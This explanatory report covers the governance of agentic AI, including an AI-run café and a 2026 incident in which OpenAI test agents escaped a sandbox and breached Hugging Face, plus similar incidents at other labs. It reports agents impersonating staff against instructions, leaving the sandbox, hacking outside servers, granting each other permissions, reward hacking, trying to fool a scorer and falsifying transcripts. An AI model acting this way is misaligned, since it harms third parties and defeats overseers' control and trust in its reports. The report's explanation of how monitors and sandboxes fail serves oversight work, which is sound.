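# Coordinating safety engineering, regulation and internal governance for agentic AI systems

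## What agentic systems are and who manages their risks

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human review of each step. The tools may include an email account, a web browser or a company's payment system. Because an agent can send emails, make purchases and delete files as well as write text, its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. To manage this risk, engineers test and restrict agents, public authorities set and enforce rules, and companies that build or use agents decide who within the company may approve what. These groups often deal with the same agent but have different information about it.

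### From answering to acting

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents with real money, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. The agent is nicknamed Mona and runs on Google's Gemini model. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the staff told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details for itself. It set up contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, and on some days it missed the bakeries' ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

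The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. In the café, the output is text that names a quantity of napkins. The decision comes when the surrounding software treats that text as an order to place, and the action comes when the order reaches the wholesaler, who delivers the napkins and sends a bill. A chatbot's user can easily keep these steps apart, so if a chatbot had put 6,000 napkins on a shopping list, the owner would have noticed and corrected the number before ordering. An agent goes through all three steps without pausing unless someone has built in a stop.

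Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that the café's agent impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and did so again after the staff told it not to. A mail system that holds every message to a public authority until a person releases it works even if the model disobeys. A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computing environment, designed to isolate a model from other systems.

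In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues rate how agentic a system is by how hard its goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to surprises and how little supervision it needs. The café's agent works in a complex environment with a great deal of independence, but it understands the physical world less well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then proposed cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. A company can give an agent the accounts and tools it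 needs to act without any proof that it will use them well.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model, in this case Google. The deployer puts an agent into use, often on another company's model. It writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides what records the agent keeps. The user gives the agent its particular task. At the café, Andon Labs is both deployer and user, but in an ordinary firm these roles may be separate, with a software vendor supplying a purchasing agent and the firm's own buyers giving it tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who is affected by an agent's action without having taken part in it. European law divides the roles somewhat differently and gives some of them other names.

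The napkins show how knowledge and control are divided among the parties in this chain. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the record of an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of placing it. A developer knows how its model behaves as the window fills, and can change that in later models, but doesn't know what is in this café's storeroom. The deployer can give the agent a stock list or cap the size of an order. The user knows roughly how many napkins a café needs. The barista, who has none of these roles, unpacks the deliveries.

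Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the parties often don't tell each other about risks. Companies keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons. Some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only from the way several companies' components interact, and stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. The law, meanwhile, tends to place the duty on the user, who may be unable to understand or control the danger.

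In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it to the public. One organisation then holds all three roles, which should make it easier to combine the knowledge. But no customer or outside vendor is there to notice when something goes wrong.

### Three kinds of effort

Safety engineering is the technical work of testing, limiting, monitoring and stopping a system. Internal governance is a company's own rules on who, up to the board, may approve, escalate, pause and disclose. Regulatory oversight covers the duties, inspections, orders and penalties that public authorities impose. The speeds in the table are rough.

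| | What it can see | What it can do | How fast it acts | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Test results, logs, the model's written reasoning; less of the business or legal setting | Restrict tools, hold actions for approval, raise alarms, shut an agent down | Seconds for an automatic stop, weeks or months for retraining | Management of the developer or deployer |
| Internal governance | Reports from engineers and staff, contracts, costs, complaints | Permit or refuse a use, assign authority, pause a project, inform outsiders | Hours to months | The board and owners, and regulators where the law says so |
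| Regulatory oversight | What companies report or hand over, complaints, inspection findings, patterns across companies | Set duties, demand documents, order a halt, impose fines | Usually months or years, faster in an emergency | Legislature, courts and the public |

AI agents can act much faster than regulators. A café's agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS. The French data protection authority ruled against Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of facial images, in December 2021 but did not fine it until October 2022. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* concludes that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with agents, and calls for continuous oversight by technical means. Reed and colleagues likewise want reviewers to have logs and test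 results in real time.

Faster controls would not replace the slower work, though. An automatic stop can block an order above a set amount, but it cannot decide whether a firm should let an agent hire people or who pays when a customer falls ill. A regulator may also spot a faint fault across twenty banks using the same model that each bank alone would take for noise.

Internal governance ought to link safety engineering and regulation, since managers can instruct engineers and must answer to regulators. But internal responsibilities are often less clear than an organisation chart suggests. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law, it found that many providers had left out important governance information and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessments.

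### Overlaps and gaps

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. Several parties may be responsible, or none may clearly be. Responsibilities overlap when two or more parties have the power or duty to deal with the same danger, and there is a gap when no single party has the knowledge, power and duty to do so.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate overlapping responsibility with an imaginary assistant. Its user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and gets an expensive, non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to give the assistant purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The overlap can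 still serve as a backup, as long as nobody cuts back on their own precautions because they expect someone else to take them. Overlapping laws create another difficulty. A bank in the European Union that uses AI for credit scoring must comply with data protection law, the AI Act, consumer credit rules, equality law and more. Reed and colleagues argue that applying these frameworks means asking incompatible questions about the same system.

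Existing law can still leave gaps. In February 2026 Ofcom was investigating the platform X over illegal AI-generated images. It had the power to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering the images, but not how the standalone Grok service, an AI image generator, created them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly describes the main task as making existing duties, now split by sector and role, work across a whole supply chain, more than creating accountability from scratch. That seems right for cases like Ofcom's, where a duty exists but doesn't extend far enough, but it helps less where nobody knew of the danger.

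### OpenAI's seven practices of 2023

The OpenAI paper came out when GPT-4 was the company's main model and agents could complete only a limited range of real tasks. Shavit and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident one could see who had departed from them. At least one person or organisation, they argued, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They proposed seven practices and attached open questions to each:

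1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task. Rare errors add up over a long series of actions, and the authors knew of few better methods than testing the whole system in conditions close to real use.
2. Limit what the agent can do, and require a person's approval for weighty actions. How does one keep a hurried approver from becoming a rubber stamp?
3. Set sensible defaults, such as an assumption that users would rather not spend money. It was unclear how a developer and a deployer should share this duty when the developer never intended the model for that use.
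4. Make the agent's activity legible, through a ledger of actions and the model's written reasoning. That reasoning does not always match how the model reached its choice.
5. Monitor automatically, with a second AI system that reviews the first. Who checks that the monitor works, especially if both systems had similar training?
6. Make actions attributable to a responsible person, for instance through an identifier for each agent. Investigators did trace the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but AI Frontiers warns that later attacks may be harder to attribute.
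7. Keep the agent interruptible, along with any further agents it has started. The authors left open when an outsider may, or must, shut down an agent whose user will not.

The paper does not present its list of seven practices as sufficient. None of them covers defending agents against hijackers. The paper expresses doubt that the sandboxes of the time could contain highly capable agents, and raises the question of how to test a sandbox without running the risk it is meant to contain. It is even more tentative about the division of labour, making no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability and setting aside how companies that share a role should split its duties. Most of the seven practices are engineering measures, and the paper leaves others to work out which manager must insist on them and which authority must check.

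### Why adding checks may not be enough

The authors recommended using the practices together, as layers of defence. How much the layers achieve depends on whether they fail on the same occasions, and a calculation with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose that a firm's purchasing agent produces 10,000 faulty orders, and that each order has to get past three checks, each of which misses 10% of the faults. If the misses are independent, an order that gets past one check is no likelier than any other to get past the next. Then 1,000 faulty orders pass the first check, 100 the second and 10 the third:

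0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three checks rely on the agent's own summary of what it bought, none can detect a fault that the summary leaves out. The 1,000 orders that pass the first check may also pass the second and third, so up to 10% get through, and a fourth check on the same summary might catch nothing more.

Most real arrangements probably fall between these two cases. Suppose the summary omits 200 of the 10,000 faults, and the checks' other misses are independent. Each check then misses those 200, plus 800 of the remaining 9,800. All three miss the 200 but only about 5 of the others, so roughly 2% of the faults escape. Any number of further checks on the summary could catch only those 5, but one person who looks at the deliveries might find most of the 200.

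In practice, separate checks often rely on the same information. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that malicious text that hijacks an agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Anthropic placed a second agent, as "CEO", above the one that ran its office shop, to set goals and approve strategies. How much such a supervisor adds depends partly on whether it has information beyond what the agent below it reports. Human oversight can have the same problem. Regulators work mainly from information and analysis that the regulated company supplies. If the company's managers in turn rely on the engineers' log, an engineer, a manager and an inspector may all have approved the same incomplete record.

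At the café, the baristas had the independent information. They put the agent's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the Hall of Shame, but this did not cancel any orders. What the baristas know has to reach someone with the authority to change the agent's limits, and someone has to have the job of asking them. This requires people in different positions to agree on who tells whom and who then acts, which adding another monitor to the agent's log would not achieve.

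Companies also have a reason to avoid such agreements. Reed and colleagues observe that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew of a fault, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Information that one regulator requires a company to collect may also expose it to penalties from two others. How the authorities treat a company that reports its own faults therefore affects how thoroughly its managers will let engineers look for them.

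## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for test answers and other ways to cheat. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user, so no contract or trade secret separated the people who understood the models from the people who could stop them. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem three times between late May and early July, but the testing still continued.

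The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers also use, and on a research model it never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to work persistently and alongside other agents, and began testing it on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. The sandbox was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store that they all shared.

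### The warnings before the intrusion

In May, agents began leaving each other messages in this store. Late that month an internal team saw one of them do so, and also saw agents using the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI did not name the team, explain whom it told or identify who could have stopped the runs. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which employee reports could trigger, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But the team may not have recognised what it saw as an incident. OpenAI later concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company's wider rules also concentrated on released models. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, cover internal use only in some cases.

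On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. The on-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in its report. A likely explanation is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack would not have looked unusual. The volume of work may also have contributed. People familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

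Late on 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. This time they acted quickly. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version in service by 6 July. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect, before those leaders had asked why the agents had made it.

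OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The decision was defensible given what the leaders knew, because they had closed the known flaw and removed the shared credentials. If they had also known about the events of late May and 27 June, they would have had to ask whether the agents would find another way. The repair had changed the store but not the models, including a research model that had trained while it could reach the message board and the internet. By the end of 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

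According to The Decoder, an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Patching makes sense when the sandbox is at fault, but it also lets an organisation close one incident after another without making anyone responsible for noticing that the same models keep causing them.

In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its companion post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead. The second wording fits the record better, at least for 27 June, when the responders had an alert and a correct diagnosis and could have asked someone to stop the run.

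### From the breach to the disclosure

The restarted tests involved tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents used the new message board and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation but did not assess the company's response.

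Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any moment, but it did not know what they were doing. It had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not connected them to these evaluations.

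Some of the agents objected. One described the project in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded that it should not take part, but no monitor was reading its transcript. Agents had also begun to give one another permissions that no person had granted. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as authorisation.

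Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not whose agents were behind it. It shut them out of its own systems two days after detecting them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had no way to stop them at the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters, which are meant to hinder attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI's agents were running without such filters.

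The disclosure also described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, that worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Someone at OpenAI who remembered the finding of 27 June might have recognised the system from this description. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

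OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it detected unusual use of credentials for the store. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. This second intrusion did not contribute to the first, but it finally led OpenAI to investigate.

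On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

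Public authorities played little part in these events. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but California's reporting law did not cover it, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only in late August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Until mid-July, only people working for OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by stopping the runs.

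### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also allowed the agents far more reasoning than its customers' agents get. The longer the agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board.

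Training had made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI rewards models in training for completing tasks, but it had too many tasks to make sure that all of them worked as intended. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way that its developer did not intend. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In later reviews, OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during one training run behind the research model.

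In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion as a search for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, and the operation did not improve the agents' scores.

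The difference matters for prevention because securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive. Identifying that motive took a close reading of the transcripts. A security team that looks only at which servers the agents reached can block the route without learning why the agents took it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone, and the lack of such an instruction remains a possible cause of the intrusion.

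### What tests in hindsight can show

After the incident, OpenAI tested its other safeguards on what had happened and said the protections around its commercial products would have flagged the agents' actions. It said a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have caught most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. It also said that, in a new version of the evaluation, the instructions and software around its commercial models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold.

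This shows that the safeguards can recognise and reduce such behaviour, but not that they would have prevented the intrusion. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. OpenAI had left the protections off because a test with all of them on does not measure what the model could do without them.

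OpenAI's second claim avoids this problem, because a monitor can watch a test without interfering with it. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had adjusted the monitors in its retrospective reviews to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed monitors were adjusted in the same way, their success on these transcripts is weak evidence that they would detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

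OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the claim. If a monitor watches 30,000 runs and wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 300 false alarms to review, which takes 150 hours at half an hour each. People who spend their shifts dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one. A fairer test would run the monitor, without further adjustment, on new incidents mixed in with ordinary runs, and count both its hits and its false alarms.

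A monitor also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but a company whose alarms rely on transcripts needs to know which ones an agent can alter.

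Even a perfect monitor could only have alerted someone. On 27 June an alert reached OpenAI's staff, who correctly identified the cause and then advised against a stop. Replaying old transcripts cannot show what the people on call would have decided two weeks later.

### The new response protocol

OpenAI's revised procedure addresses that decision. The company is adding rules for misalignment to its response plan. The table lists the main parts of the procedure with the dates on which they might have changed the outcome.

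| Part of the protocol | What it settles | Where it might have helped | Status in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to leave the sandbox or unauthorised coordination between agents | Late May, when a team saw both | In development |
| 30-minute rule | When responders should pause a run | 27 June, when they advised against stopping | In use for the most severe alerts |
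| Named owners | Which security, safety and other teams must join the response | 5 July, when the leaders did not know about the message board | Still to be specified |
| Decision rights | Who may pause a run, isolate systems, inform outsiders and approve a restart | 7 July, when testing resumed | Still to be specified |

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, so the pause may come up to an hour after detection. On 19 July, a pause after an hour would still have stopped the agents more than an hour and a half before they read the 956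 secrets.

The new rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June found real activity, linked it to a hacking test and judged it tolerable. If a team may call an alert false because a test explains it, responders could make the same decision under the new rule. To prevent this, the severity triggers would have to state that unauthorised coordination between agents requires a pause, whatever the test. OpenAI named such coordination as one of the signals it intends to cover, but had not yet decided which response each severity level requires.

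The owners are teams, and listing them may not settle who decides when security wants a pause and research wants its results. Decision rights are meant to settle this. They also cover who approves restarts, which may prove the most valuable part, because whoever approves a restart has a reason to ask what earlier responders found. OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends the evaluation if nobody answers a page.

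OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also shut down the research model and later paused some of its other training. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, and a board committee have reviewed the changes. Neither body appears in OpenAI's account of the weeks before 19 July.

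### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything, so these intrusions might never have been discovered without the review.

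Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Either company could have checked the connection, and both could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. This is the overlap that Shavit and colleagues described with their imaginary plane ticket, but here neither company's precautions backed up the other's. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review found the first suspicious transcripts, and informed Irregular and the affected organisations four days later.

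Claude Opus 4.7 carried on despite signs that its targets were real. Mythos 5 considered that they might be real but convinced itself that they were not, and a newer research model stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable view of the open connection but a less convincing one of Opus 4.7's behaviour. The instructions had set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks clearer ones might have prevented the problem.

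Meta disclosed a similar mistake in August. A testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model then exploited a security flaw at another company, as Scientific American reported.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, had its own incident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

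AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Within minutes the people running the evaluation were reading the agent's transcript, and within an hour they had ended every run. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin ending runs, though they faced a more complicated intrusion. AISI was slower to detect the problem than to respond to it. The agents had been at work since 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself.

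## OpenAI's pauses and its move to safety cases

OpenAI interrupted the training of its newest models twice in the three months after the July intrusion, and it began to write rules on when training may continue. The rules use the idea of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where operators have to convince a public regulator, but so far OpenAI's training teams have to convince the company's executives instead.

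### The August pause

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI paused because of the July intrusion and because Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the intrusion, showed early signs of exceptional hacking ability.

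OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

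The disruption went well beyond the two weeks. Right after the intrusion, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work in turn and let some resume under tighter controls, giving priority to safety and alignment research. Many Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to show how the models behaved. The largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment. The company did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

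Resumed work needed a stronger sandbox and monitoring. In July, agents had reached the internet by breaking into a shared service, and the new sandbox was designed so that breaking into one such service would no longer be enough. For monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. When a detector reacts, larger automated investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

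Part of this supervision relies on the model's written reasoning, which is not always a reliable guide to its goals. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to give models as little reason as possible to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

### The September pause

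OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, but the pause did not cover weaker models. On 29 September, the Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI had announced the pause that day, nine days after it began.

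OpenAI had become much quicker to pause. On 27 June, its responders knew that agents were moving through the internal network and let them continue. In September, the company paused its most important training for eleven days because of one model's limited access.

Before it resumed, OpenAI strengthened the environment in which it trains and tests these models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company uses its strongest models to attack the environment's barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups their findings into three categories: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The agents in July had already done the second and third. Engineers can fix the weaknesses that tests reveal, but finding so many in a rebuilt system makes it likely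 that others remain.

### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, as structured and defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a closed sandbox may be dangerous with an email account. Suppose that a company wants to run a hacking test over a weekend. Its safety case might go like this:

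1. **Claim.** During this test, this model's agents will not enter any system outside the company.
2. **Argument.** The agents have no connection to the internet. If they find one anyway, a monitor will notice within ten minutes and stop them within one more, and they would need at least an hour to break into anything.
3. **Evidence.** Testers tried for a week to get out of the sandbox and failed. The monitor caught 97 of 100 staged escapes. In trials, the stop took 40 seconds. Last year's model needed an hour for its fastest break-in.
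4. **Acceptance.** Someone outside the test team reads the case and approves it, rejects it or attaches conditions. The approval lapses if the company changes the model or the sandbox.

Written out like this, the case has an obvious weak point, because the one-hour figure comes from last year's model and the new one may be faster. A reviewer could demand new measurements or require that the test run during the week, when more staff are around. The restart of 7 July rested on a similar but unwritten argument, that the agents had used a known flaw and OpenAI had closed it. If someone had been required to write that argument down, a reviewer could have asked for evidence that no other route existed.

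British nuclear law separates the author of a safety case from the body that accepts it. The operator writes the case, since it knows the plant. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public authority, assess it and can withhold permission for important steps, such as restarting a reactor after its periodic shutdown for inspection. In aviation, similarly, a manufacturer shows that its aircraft meets the rules, and an authority certifies it.

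The division can fail when the authority relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing and did not fully understand a new part of the plane's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Unlike a turbine, an AI model may also recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

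### The September guidelines

OpenAI published these guidelines on 28 September, before the runs resumed on 1 October. It wants to make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, the company was still implementing the measures, so the resumed runs may not have met all of them.

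The technical safeguards cover training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the training tasks, and agents to find and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also wants to track whether models realise they are being tested. Engineers must protect both the sandbox and the research network around it, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. In response to an incident in July, when some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, engineers must also store records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

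Under the operational guidelines, once the safety case is ready, a colleague who did not write it looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account.

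Linking safety to performance reviews gives research leaders a reason to care about it before something goes wrong, but it may also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor afterwards. The dissent report is the better protection because it makes one person responsible for finding what the others have missed, a job nobody had on 7 July.

OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs when someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that undermines an accepted safety case. Acceptance is therefore provisional. A report of agents leaving each other messages, like the one in May, would now count against any case that assumed the agents worked separately.

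For serious incidents, the guidelines call for experiments to find the cause of the behaviour. Researchers might remove one component of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or run the model again from the same point to see how often it recurs. IT之家 reports that they must also trace where a misaligned model's output went, because OpenAI may have used it to train or grade other models. Employees receive regular updates and can ask for the original records. OpenAI must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

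### The November rules and the Control Room

On 18 November OpenAI set out rules for each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In research, the main protection is the sandbox. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When OpenAI's own staff use the model, the emphasis moves to alignment tests and close monitoring, because a useful assistant needs access to real files and tools. Once customers have it, OpenAI must also guard against misuse and against faults that are rare in any one conversation but frequent across millions. A model must pass one review before staff use it and another before release.

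The review before staff use fills a gap in the older rules, which focused on release. An episode from earlier in the year shows why OpenAI needs this review and what it may miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so a review based on those tests would have let it through. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests.

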